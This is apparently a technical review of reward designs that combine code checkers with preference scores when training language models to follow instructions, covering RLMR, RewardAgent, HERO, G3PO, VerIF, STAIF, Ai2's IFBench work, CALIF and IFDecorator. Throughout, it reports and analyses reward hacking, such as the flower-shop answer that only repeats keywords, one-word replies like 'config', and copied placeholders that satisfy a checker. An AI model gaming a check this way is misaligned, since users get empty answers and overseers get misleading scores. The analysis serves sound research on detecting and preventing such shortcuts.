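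In direct comparisons of overall performance, RLMR won 45.5% of the time against the model trained only on the writing score and 33.5% against equal weighting. These figures are hard to interpret without the split between ties and losses. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which is exactly 45.5 plus half of the remaining 54.5. It may therefore count every comparison that RLMR didn't win as a tie worth half a win, which would make the figure too high if any of them were losses.

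One of the paper's examples casts doubt on treating every violation as a failure. A doctor asks for a reply to a patient's thank-you letter and specifies the first and last sentences of the body word for word. The model trained on the writing score wrote a warm letter but left out the required opening. The equal-weight model included both sentences, with formulaic text between them. The warm letter received 3 points and the formulaic one 2, so better writing outweighed a broken hard requirement in the evaluation itself.

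RLMR's letter received 4 points for being warm and including both sentences. But it is followed by a note that describes the letter as full of warmth and care. *Writing-Zero* counts this kind of self-praise as a sign of reward hacking, but none of the doctor's requirements would have led the verifier to penalise it.

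## RewardAgent, HERO and G3PO: three ways to join a checker to a preference score

Tencent's RLMR penalty changes with each group of answers, and a well-written answer that breaks a requirement can still score above a dull one that complies. RewardAgent, HERO and G3PO use fixed rules instead. RewardAgent adds the checker's result to a preference score, while HERO and G3PO rank answers by the checker's result first and use the preference score only to order answers with the same result.

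Suppose a compliant answer has a preference score of 6.0 and a violating one has 7.5. If compliance adds 1 point, the violating answer still wins by 7.5 to 7.0, because the bonus is smaller than its 1.5-point lead. If a gate sets the reward of every violating answer to zero, the compliant answer wins by 6.0 to 0. The compliant answer also wins under a strict ordering, which compares compliance first and uses preference scores only to break ties.

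This kind of gate depends on where the preference scale has its zero. Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, because only the differences between them matter. If both scores were 10 points lower, the gate would compare −4.0 with 0 and pick the non-compliant answer, while a strict ordering would still pick the compliant one.

### RewardAgent: adding written checks to a preference score

Peng and colleagues designed RewardAgent to write its own code checkers. A language model reads the request and decides whether to check requirements, facts, both or neither. To check requirements, it lists the hard requirements stated in the request and writes a short Python function for each. If a function crashes, the model receives the error message and rewrites the code. Each function returns 1 or 0 for an answer, and the average is the compliance score. The fact check looks for points on which two answers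 disagree, gathers evidence on them and scores each answer. The total is

reward = λ × preference score + w₁ × compliance + w₂ × factual accuracy

with all three weights set to 1. A check that the model didn't ask for drops out of the sum.

The preference score comes from ArmoRM. Its model card, RLHFlow's *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, says that scores lie between 0 and 1, so the pair with 6.0 and 7.5 could not occur in RewardAgent. When a request has one requirement, meeting it counts for as much as the whole preference scale, so polish can't outweigh it. Averaging weakens this protection when there are several requirements. With four, breaking one lowers the score by 0.25, and a preference lead of 0.3 more than makes up for that loss. A better result on the fact check can also make up for it.

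ArmoRM alone scores the compliant answer higher in about 63% of the Tsinghua pairs. The table compares this with the results for RewardAgent and for a version in which a language model's direct score replaces one of the checks.

| Version of RewardAgent | With GPT-4o mini | With small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.5% | 66.9% |
| Direct score instead of the fact check | 73.6% | 65.8% |
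| Direct score instead of the requirement check | 60.4% | 57.2% |
| Direct scores instead of both | 58.8% | 57.2% |
| Requirement check always on, fact check off | 77.5% | 68.5% |

Without the requirement check, RewardAgent did slightly worse than ArmoRM alone, so the improvement came from having GPT-4o mini write code, not from having it score the answers. The improvement was largest for pairs whose rejected answer broke only one requirement, where accuracy rose from 59.5% to 78.0%.

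Even when it always ran the right check, RewardAgent chose the wrong response in more than a fifth of the pairs. Some of the requirements concern content or style, which this code doesn't test, and some of the labels may be wrong.

Peng and colleagues also used RewardAgent to pick the best of 32 answers. It chose better answers than ArmoRM did on IFEval, CELLO (a test of complex instructions) and a set of factual questions, whether Llama3-8B or GPT-4o had written the answers.

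In the RewardAgent training experiment, each grader, including the RewardAgent built on small open models, picked the best and worst answers to a request. Those pairs were then used to train a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with DPO.

| Who chose the training pairs | Source of the answers | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | – | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
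| GPT-4 | Various models | 56.8 | 62.0 | 6.0 |
| ArmoRM | Various models | 58.6 | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| RewardAgent | Various models | 59.4 | 60.1 | 5.8 |
| ArmoRM | Zephyr itself | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
| RewardAgent | Zephyr itself | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

The checks made a clear difference only when Zephyr had written the answers. One explanation is that answers from a single model are closer in general quality, so more of the comparisons depend on compliance. Peng and colleagues report that RewardAgent's pairs consistently led to better results than GPT-4's, but when the answers came from various models, RewardAgent's pairs led to lower scores than GPT-4's on both CELLO and MT-Bench.

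### HERO: ranking answers within the checker's groups

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) presents HERO, a method developed for mathematics, where the checker compares a model's final answer with a known solution. These checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. On 750 answers to problems chosen for being hard to check, one widely used checker accepted none of the wrong answers but only 68.4% of the correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers at its most lenient threshold, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

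HERO splits the answers to a problem into those that pass the check and those that fail. Within each group, it calculates an answer's position from its reward model score:

position = (score − lowest score in group) / (highest score in group − lowest score in group)

The reward is then

- (1 − β) + 2β × position, if the answer passes
- −α + 2α × position, if it fails

With α and β both at 0.05, passing answers score between 0.95 and 1.05 and failing ones between −0.05 and 0.05. Every passing answer ranks above every failing one as long as α + β is less than 1.

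In the pair with 6.0 and 7.5, each answer is alone in its group. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, so both positions are 0. The compliant answer gets 0.95 and the violating one −0.05. The result would be the same if the violating answer's preference score were 75.

The next table compares HERO with simpler rewards. All the runs trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. HardVerify-Math is a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the known solutions.

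| Reward | Average of four easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Checker only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted mix, 10% checker | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Weighted mix, 50% checker | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Weighted mix, 90% checker | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

A weighted mix of the two signals was hardly better than the checker alone, and sometimes worse. Tao and colleagues argue that unrestricted reward model scores blur the meaning of a correct answer. The difference in scale may be part of the problem. In a run that used only the reward model, its average score climbed from below 5 to above 30 within 100 training steps, while the checker's result always stays between 0 and 1. But too little weight on the checker can't be the whole explanation, since giving it 90% of the weight worked less well than giving it 50%.

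*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes the same difficulty in image generation, where a preference score and a pass-or-fail checklist vary by very different amounts within a group. The signal that varies more dominates the sum, which makes the weight hard to set. The paper uses GDPO, which normalises each signal within the group before adding them. This improved both faithfulness to the prompt and the preference score, whereas training on either one alone worsened the other.

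However, GDPO doesn't guarantee that the compliant answer will score higher. In a group of two, normalising turns any gap between the scores into +1 and −1, as with Tencent's two slogans. If the violating answer has the higher preference score, the compliant answer gets +1 for compliance and −1 for preference, the violating answer gets the reverse, and both total 0.

HERO's advantage was less consistent in other runs. When Qwen3-4B trained on hard-to-check problems, HERO scored 59.0 on HardVerify-Math and the reward model alone scored 59.2. When OctoThinker-8B trained on easily checked problems, HERO scored 28.4 and the checker alone scored 31.6. HERO still had the higher average over the two hard-to-check tests in both cases.

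Some of HERO's gain came from a second component, which gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Leaving it out lowered the HardVerify-Math score from 73.2 to 69.4. The published formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same weight, but GRPO would cancel that weight when it divides by the standard deviation. The weight could therefore have had this effect only if the training code applied it after that step or skipped the step.

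### G3PO: correctness first, preference second

Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, use only the order of the answers and ignore the size of the gaps between their scores. Their preference score comes from a process reward model, which rates the steps of the reasoning as well as the result. For each question, G3PO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G answers, and each one gets a correctness result and a preference score.
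2. G3PO sorts the answers by correctness and then, among answers with the same result, by preference score. Answers that tie on both share the average of their ranks.
3. It converts each rank into an advantage of 2 − (rank − 1) × 4/(G − 1), so the best answer gets +2 and the worst −2.

In the pair, the compliant answer gets +2 and the violating one −2. Larger groups bring out differences between the rules. The four delivery messages from earlier had reward model scores of 8, 6, 5 and 5, and only the first broke the word limit. These are their advantages, using GRPO's formula for the first three rules:

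| Answer | Add 1 for compliance | Gate | HERO | G3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long message (violates the limit) | +1.51 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −2 |
| Short message 1 | +0.30 | +0.85 | +0.72 | +2 |
| Short message 2 | −0.90 | +0.43 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Short message 3 | −0.90 | +0.43 | +0.50 | 0 |

Both HERO and G3PO rank the violating answer last, but G3PO gives the preference score far more influence among the three compliant answers. G3PO reinforces only the best of them, while HERO reinforces all three.

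Ranking compliant answers first also doesn't ensure that only they become more likely. If only one answer in a group of eight is compliant, G3PO gives the three best-scoring non-compliant answers advantages of +1.43, +0.86 and +0.29, which makes them more likely too. HERO, with α and β at 0.05, would give all seven non-compliant answers a negative advantage.

Pronesti and colleagues tested G3PO on seven mathematics benchmarks, multiple-choice medical questions and risk-of-bias assessment, which means judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. The table shows average accuracy. The starting models have 7 billion parameters. The comparisons with weighted sums and GDPO cover only mathematics.

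| Training signal | Risk of bias | Medical questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 |
| Correctness only | 57.7 | 62.7 | 37.4 |
| Preference only, by rank | 54.7 | – | 37.1 |
| Sum, 50% correctness | – | – | 37.5 |
| Sum, 80% correctness | – | – | 39.5 |
| GDPO | – | – | 37.6 |
| G3PO | 59.5 | 65.2 | 42.1 |

Something other than the strict priority of correctness seems to explain G3PO's gain, although Pronesti and colleagues attribute it to that priority. Their own analysis shows that a weighted sum always puts correct answers first if the weight on correctness exceeds the other weight times the range of the preference score. For preference scores between 0 and 1, any weight above 50% is enough. At 80%, a correct answer gets at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.2. That sum therefore ranks answers in the same order as G3PO, yet it scored 2.6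 points lower.

The rest of the gain must come from something other than the order, perhaps the even spacing of the ranks, which gives small differences in preference more weight. Some of it may be chance, because the mathematics results come from one training run per method.

Putting correctness first also didn't stop the model from exploiting the preference score, though it limited the damage. When training on mathematics lasted three times as long, the average preference score under G3PO rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and answers grew from 395 to 740 tokens, while accuracy slipped from 78.1% to 77.6%. With an equal sum of the two scores, the preference score rose to 0.91, answers reached 981 tokens and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%.

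Giving the checker priority also makes its mistakes more harmful. If the checker wrongly rejects an answer, G3PO ranks that answer below every accepted one, however good it is. In a weighted sum, a high preference score could partly offset the error.

### When every answer in a group fails

Under a pure gate, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. If the limit is 15 words, for example, a 16-word answer gets the same reward as a 28-word one. HERO and G3PO rank the failed answers by preference score, so the model still learns from them, but what it learns then depends entirely on the reward model.

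Suppose all four delivery messages broke the limit and still scored 8, 6, 5 and 5. HERO would rescale the scores to between −0.05 and 0.05, but GRPO would then divide by their small spread, undoing the rescaling. The advantages would be +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, the same as without a checker. G3PO would give the first message an advantage of +2. If that message were the 28-word text and another had 16 words, training would reinforce the one further from the limit.

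In mathematics, ranking the failed answers helped. When Tao and colleagues gave all passing answers the same reward and used graded rewards only for failing ones, accuracy rose from 59.4 to 61.4 on the easily checked tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on the harder ones. Some answers fail only because the checker doesn't recognise them as correct, and a reward model trained to judge mathematics can often find them. In groups with both passing and failing answers, AceMath-7B-RM scored a random passing answer above a random failing one 79% of the time on average.

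General reward models are much worse at judging whether text meets hard requirements, and on the IFEval pairs they did little better than guessing. Word counters also seldom reject an answer that complies, so few answers in the failed group were rejected by mistake. Ranking that group by preference would therefore mostly reward polish.

A checker can itself supply a better signal by measuring how far an answer is from complying. It could deduct points for each extra word or give partial credit for each requirement met. G3PO's ordering could use such a score directly, because it can compare any two numbers. But with partial credit, meeting one requirement can make up for missing another, as in RewardAgent.

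### Results on text requirements

The main results for HERO and G3PO come from questions with known answers, where passing the check means the answer is right. Meeting a word limit says much less about whether a response is good. A strict ordering places an irrelevant one-word reply that meets the limit above a helpful message that is one word too long. The preference score can't correct this, because it only ranks answers with the same check result.

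In the only test of G3PO on longer text, Pronesti and colleagues gave their medical models 2,242 open-ended questions, and Claude Opus 5 marked the answers against a rubric for each question. The model trained with G3PO scored 48.1%, compared with 45.4% for the model trained on correctness alone. This suggests that the benefit isn't limited to multiple-choice answers, but the rubrics measure medical content rather than compliance with limits on length or format.

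*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trains directly on requirements for text. Code checks length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, checks all the other requirements, such as tone. Each check scores 1 only if the answer meets every requirement it covers, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

This average does not include a preference score, so a lead of 7.5 to 6.0 would not affect it. Meeting one kind of requirement can still make up for failing the other. An answer that breaks the word limit but has the right tone gets 0.5, the same as one that keeps to the limit but has the wrong tone.

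The team trained Tülu 3 SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model from Ai2, with several versions of this reward. CFBench covers a broad mix of requirements, and the Multi-IF figures are for the third turn of a conversation.

| Who checks the requirements | IFEval, strict | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard ones only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| QwQ-32B for soft ones only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
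| QwQ-32B for all | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft (VerIF) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |

Adding code checks to QwQ's judgments of soft requirements raised the IFEval score by 8.3 points and lowered the CFBench score by one point. Training with code checks alone gave the worst results of all the trained versions, probably because about 78% of the requirements in the training data are soft and received no reward in that run. Replacing QwQ with Qwen2.5-72B, the model that Tencent used as its verifier, removed much of the IFEval gain.

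Another option is to use the two signals in separate training stages, as *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does. The first stage uses a variant of DPO to teach soft requirements by comparing one good answer with three that omit or contradict them. The second uses GRPO with code checkers, and its reward is the share of hard requirements met. No preference score can offset a violation in the second stage, but because the reward gives partial credit, meeting one hard requirement can still make up for missing another.

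STAIF raised Qwen2.5-7B's strict score from 69.4% to 87.0% on IFEval and from 24.4% to 44.2% on IFBench. Running the same two methods in sequence, with each applied to all the requirements, reached 84.5% and 41.1%. Separating the requirements therefore added 2.5 points on IFEval and 3.1 on IFBench, measured in a single run.

The lead over VerIF is much larger, at 50.3% to 23.5% on IFBench with the same starting model, though the training data may explain much of it. STAIF had more training requests, and 53% of its requirements were hard ones.

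Pyatkin and colleagues at Ai2 tested what happens when a quality signal and a checker reward the same answer during training, which neither VerIF nor STAIF does. They used a threshold on a reward model's score as the quality signal. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the starting model to estimate whether an answer still fits the request.

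CALIF calculates how likely the starting model would be to write the answer if the request had no added requirements. Two of that model's answers, one written with the requirements and one without, set the acceptable range. An answer within the range gets a bonus of 0.1, but only if it meets at least one requirement. An answer above the range gets no reward at all, because rewarding high likelihood without a limit had led models to repeat phrases.

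The training requests have one to five requirements, so each is worth at least 0.2 and the bonus can't make up for breaking one. However, a fully compliant answer above the upper limit of the range gets 0, which is less than an answer within the range gets for meeting one requirement out of five.

Yoon and colleagues trained five model set-ups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the averages. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well the answers dealt with the underlying request.

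| | Compliance on IFBench (out of 100) | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Checker only | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept the quality of the answers but improved compliance by less than half as much as the checker alone. This trade-off did not appear with HERO and G3PO in mathematics, where adding a preference score usually led to more correct answers than using only the checker. Rewarding sound reasoning helps a model reach the right solution, whereas rewarding warm, thorough writing does not help it stay under 15 words.

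## Ai2's instruction-following training: what happens when only the checker pays

When a code checker supplies the whole reward, a response that breaks a requirement gets no credit for polish. But a checker that tests only a word limit also gives no credit for answering the question, so it would accept the single word "banana" as a delivery message. If empty answers pass more reliably than useful ones, training makes empty answers more common.

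Ai2's *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that some training runs with an 8-billion-parameter model reached 84.8% on IFEval, but those models tended to do worse on other tests. A year later, Pyatkin and colleagues at Ai2 studied this kind of training in detail.

### New requirements for training and testing

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models too narrowly on the test's 25 types of requirement. They wrote 58 other types for a new test, IFBench, and another 29 for training. The IFBench types include using every standard punctuation mark, keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. They added these requirements to unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and people checked that each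 requirement suited its request. On the resulting 300 prompts, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

The team added several requirements to each of a set of ordinary requests from Tülu 3's training data, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. The requirements came from IFEval and the 29 new types, never from IFBench. The model wrote 16 answers to each request, code checked them, and GRPO reinforced those that met more requirements than the average for the 16.

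Training on up to five or six requirements at once worked better than training on up to three, although IFEval prompts contain at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Using the same checks to pick pairs for DPO was less effective than GRPO. From the same starting model and prompts, DPO scored 79.7 on IFEval and GRPO scored 89.7.

The main experiment started from Tülu 3 DPO, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers to general requests with a reference model's answers.

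| Reward used to train Tülu 3 DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Checker only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| Checker and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | – | – |

The paper's introduction gives the checker-only IFBench score as 45.9, but in its tables that score belongs to a model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

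Since IFBench's requirements were absent from the training data, the gain of 19.1 points shows that the model learned something more general than IFEval's 25 types of requirement. Its maths and knowledge scores barely fell, but its AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third. The team hadn't added requirements to the AlpacaEval requests, so the model wasn't giving up quality to obey one.

The result was more extreme for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. Checker-only training taught it to meet requirements but did not make it a useful assistant. It scored 53.7 on IFBench, above both GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 1.1 on AlpacaEval.

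### The flower shop

One of the training paper's examples is a word problem. A flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more a day for every 1-yuan price cut. The user asks which price cut maximizes profit and what that profit is. The prompt also requires a response of at least 972 words that uses the word "interview" at least five times, includes the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and has at least six highlighted passages.

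The trained model's answer consists only of those keywords in bold, repeated over and over, with no arithmetic or price. A few lines of algebra give the solution, a cut of 19.60 yuan for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The model could have put those lines anywhere among the repetitions without breaking a requirement, but they would have earned no reward.

The model met a minimum length here by repeating itself, but many other requirements are easiest to meet by writing very little. A one-word answer can't repeat a word too often, put two words with the same first letter side by side, or exceed a maximum length. On IFBench's word-level requirements, the Tülu model's compliance rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, the largest gain in any category. When Yoon and colleagues repeated this kind of training on other models, word-level requirements again brought the largest gain in compliance, along with the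 largest drop in quality and much shorter answers.

Checker-only rewards are still in use. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a training stage that follows Ai2's recipe, with a reward proportional to the share of requirements met, and argues that fixed checkers avoid the reward hacking that comes with a learned reward model. Polish alone can't raise the score from a word counter, but the flower-shop answer is reward hacking too, since it raises the measured reward while moving away from what the user wanted.

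### Adding a reward model's verdict

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct the problem by adding a quality signal from Tülu 3's own reward model. The final reward is

- the checker's reward + 1, if the checker's reward is above 0 and the reward model scores the answer above 7
- the checker's reward − 0.5, if the checker's reward is above 0 and the reward model's score is 7 or lower
- the checker's reward unchanged, if it is 0

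They chose 7 because it was about the average score that the reward model gave.

This recovered most of the AlpacaEval score, which ended 1.9 points below its starting value instead of 12.2. On IFEval, the model kept 5.0 of the 11.1 points gained with the checker alone, or 45%. On IFBench, it kept 4.5 of 19.1, or 24%. Pyatkin and colleagues call the combination a good way to balance the two aims, but it lost about three quarters of the gain on IFBench, which tests requirements the model had not practised. Some of that loss may be due to less training, since the mixed run lasted 1,100 steps with eight answers per request, while their other runs used 16 answers and typically took about 2,000 steps.

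The formula may also let good writing make up for missed requirements. Suppose a request has five requirements, each worth 0.2. A dull answer that meets all five gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a well-written answer that meets only one gets 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. A dull answer that meets one gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, less than the 0 for an answer that meets none. If each requirement were worth 2 points, the more compliant answer would score higher in both comparisons. The paper doesn't give the weights, so it is unclear how much of the lost compliance came from this.

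The fixed threshold is another weakness, because reward model scores aren't comparable between requests. If every answer to a difficult request scores below 7, every passing answer loses 0.5, whether it's useful or empty.

Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, used a threshold that adapts to the request. They were training a model for the technology company T-Tech, mainly for use in Russian, with a reward based on requirement checks. The model soon learned to write minimal answers with no real content. They then penalised any passing answer that scored below the average of a stronger model's answers to the same prompt. With this correction, accuracy on a Russian version of IFEval rose from 78.7% to 82.7%. Scores rose from 92.5 to 94.9 on a public Russian chat test but fell from 66.0 to 64.3 on the company's own chat test.

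### Frontier models and Olmo 3

Yoon and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in frontier models. They gave each model the IFBench requests with and without the added requirement. Three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then rated from 1 to 10 how well the answers dealt with the request itself. Every model in this comparison scored highly without the requirement. Scores fell when it was added, and they fell most for the models with the highest compliance.

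In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the checker but scored 2.00. The model could have met the requirement and still given an explanation, since an explanation can easily contain five numbers.

These models differ in many ways besides how their developers trained them to follow instructions, so the comparison can't show that checker rewards caused the drop. Ai2's Olmo 3 models are better evidence, because Ai2 released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the later version complied more often with IFBench's requirements but gave lower-quality answers.

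Ai2 had tried to prevent this. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training on IFEval requirements alone raised the IFEval score but lowered the AlpacaEval score, so Ai2 mixed in mathematics, programming and ordinary chat requests, with an AI judge scoring the chat answers. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, training on the mixture produced a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high, though the final models had less consistent results.

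| Olmo 3 model | IFBench, before → after reinforcement learning | AlpacaEval 2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 28.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Think 32B, 750 steps | 34.4 → 47.6 | 78.6 → 74.2 |
| Think 32B, 2,300 steps | 34.4 → 68.1 | 78.6 → 69.1 |
| Instruct 7B | 29.3 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 36.3 → 39.7 | 69.7 → 59.8 |

AlpacaEval scores typically vary by about 1.2 points between runs, so the small rise for Think 7B could be due to chance. Longer training of the 32B Think model raised its IFBench score a lot and lowered its AlpacaEval score, as one would expect if the checker's reward caused the drop. But the 32B Instruct model lost 9.9 points on AlpacaEval while gaining only 3.4 on IFBench. Its score on a competition mathematics test nearly doubled in the same stage, so training on mathematics may have contributed to the AlpacaEval drop.

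The AI judge's reward applied only to the chat requests. For a request with checkable requirements, *Olmo 3* describes a reward of 1 if the answer met them all and 0 otherwise, regardless of how useful the answer was. This could explain how a model can keep its AlpacaEval score and still give poor answers to IFBench prompts.

### CALIF: using the starting model as the measure of relevance

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what a checker reward leaves out. Let x be the request, c the added requirements and y an answer. The probability of y as a response to both is

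p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term measures whether the answer meets the requirements, which the checker tests. The second measures how plausible the answer is as a response to the request alone. "Banana" and "Your Friday delivery will come on Saturday instead" both meet a 15-word limit, but only the second term can separate them, because "banana" is a very improbable reply to a request for a delivery notice.

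CALIF estimates the second term by averaging the log probability that the starting model gives each token of the answer, with the requirements left out of the request:

ℓ(y) = (1/T) × Σ log p(token t | x, earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens. Bayes' rule calls for the sum instead of the average, but every extra token lowers the sum, so using it would favour short answers. The average has a different flaw. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the next repetition is highly predictable, so repetition raises the average.

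CALIF's range for ℓ guards against both kinds of empty answer. The starting model's answer to the full prompt sets the lower bound, and its answer to the request alone sets the upper bound. An answer below the range is probably less relevant than what the model wrote before training, so it keeps the checker's reward but doesn't get the 0.1 bonus. An answer above the range is suspiciously predictable and receives no reward.

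Yoon and colleagues tested each part on Qwen3-1.7B. The "typical token probability" in the table is the average log probability converted back into an ordinary probability.

| Reward used to train Qwen3-1.7B | Compliance on IFBench | Quality (out of 10) | Typical token probability | Average length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2 | 3.98 | 22% | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 0.3% | 152 |
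| Checker plus a bonus that rises with likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 51% | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | 0.1% | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | 30% | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 24% | 550 |

When the checker was the only source of reward, answers shrank to less than a third of their former length and were very improbable replies to the request under the starting model. Rewarding likelihood directly made answers long, repetitive and even worse. Both bounds were needed to maintain quality.

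A bonus of 0.1 has a large influence, and even 0.001 was enough to preserve quality, probably because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group. If all eight answers meet every requirement and three of them fall within the range, those three get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001. As more answers comply, the bonus alone determines the advantages in more groups.

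A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model did not work as well. When the penalty was high enough to restore quality to 3.98, compliance was 23.0, barely above its starting value.

Across Yoon and colleagues' five set-ups, checker-only training lowered quality by an average of 1.55 points, while CALIF preserved quality and kept an average of 43% of the compliance gain. Ai2's mixed reward kept an average of 24% of the gain on IFBench, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because they cover different models. On Tülu 3 DPO, the model both teams trained, CALIF scored 29.8 on IFBench and Ai2's mixed reward scored 30.

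Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with a reward closer to Ai2's, which gave a bonus of 0.1 to passing answers that an AI judge rated above its own average. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, Tülu scored 26.9 for compliance and 5.43 for quality, compared with 29.8 and 5.23 with CALIF. Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode scored 41.0 and 5.32 with the judge, and 43.3 and 4.95 with CALIF. The quality comparison favours the judge-based reward, because its judge used the same prompt in training as the final evaluation did. CALIF is more practical in that it needs no second model.

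### Making relevance a condition

*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) added a yes-or-no intent check, in which an AI judge identifies the purpose of the request and decides whether the answer fulfils it. The answer receives a reward only if it passes both this check and the requirement checks, so meeting the requirements can't make up for missing the user's purpose, or vice versa.

Guo and colleagues give the example of a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets, such as "<<title>>". A model can satisfy the checker by copying "<<title>>" instead of writing a title. To measure how often models take such shortcuts, the researchers wrote trap requests and used fixed rules to detect copied placeholders, dummy lists, trivial repetition and copied section markers. The intent check lowered the shortcut rate from 14.5% to 7.6%.

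A model trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, while the best model trained with it scored 87.4%. Some of that difference may have come from answers that passed IFEval's checks without doing what the user asked. The intent check itself depends on an AI judge, so an irrelevant answer can still pass if the judge accepts it.

### How much of the quality loss is real?

Ai2 and Yoon et al. both measured quality with AI judges that were given the request but not the added requirement. An answer in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will score badly with such a judge, however well the model handled the task. The judges' prompt also lists depth and creativity among its criteria, so it may favour long, polished answers. A lower score could therefore reflect either a loss of quality from obeying the requirement or the judges' own bias.

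Three of IFBench's 58 requirement types prevent the model from answering the request. One requires it to output only a given sentence and ignore all other requests, another to repeat the request with one word changed and not answer it, and a third to copy a span of words from the prompt. A reply that follows any of these deserves full marks for compliance but looks useless to a judge that sees only the original request. Each prompt has one or two requirements, so if all types are about equally common, these three affect between 5% and 10% of prompts. Even if training lowered quality on all of those prompts from 4.5 to 1, the average would fall by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, compared with the observed drop of 1.55.

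It is harder to estimate how much obeying other requirements lowers quality, but a comparison by Yoon and colleagues helps. Under checker-only training, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where the starting model broke a requirement and the trained model met it. Complying could account for some of that drop. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where both models met the requirement. The requirement can't explain this second drop, because the starting model had already met it with better answers. With CALIF, quality on such prompts rose by 0.01.

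One of these prompts asks what a Python function does and forbids using any word more than five times. The starting model explained the function in three sentences, stayed within the limit and scored 7. After checker-only training, the model's whole answer was "config", which scored 1.

A more serious objection is that AI judges often favour longer answers, and checker-only training made many answers shorter. This could account for part of the 1.26 points and part of the fall on AlpacaEval. Tests with specific criteria leave less room for the judges' preferences. Yoon and colleagues compared five models on nine measures from three such tests, AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. Checker-only training improved on the starting model in 14 of the 45 comparisons, and CALIF did so in 40. Tülu's ComplexBench score for useful and factually correct content fell from 58.9 to 50.0 with the checker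 alone and stayed at 58.6 with CALIF.

Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode improved on several of these measures even with checker-only training. The share of its AdvancedIF answers that met every criterion rose from 41.1% to 44.6%, although CALIF raised it further, to 46.2%. Models that begin with stronger answers may rely less on shortcuts, but five set-ups are too few to establish that.

Guo and colleagues used fixed rules to identify shortcuts in responses to their trap requests, so the shortcut rate can't come from a judge's preference for longer or more elegant answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with scripted checks alone, the rate peaked at 65.7%. The requests were designed to elicit shortcuts, so this figure is a poor guide to how often the model would take them in ordinary use.

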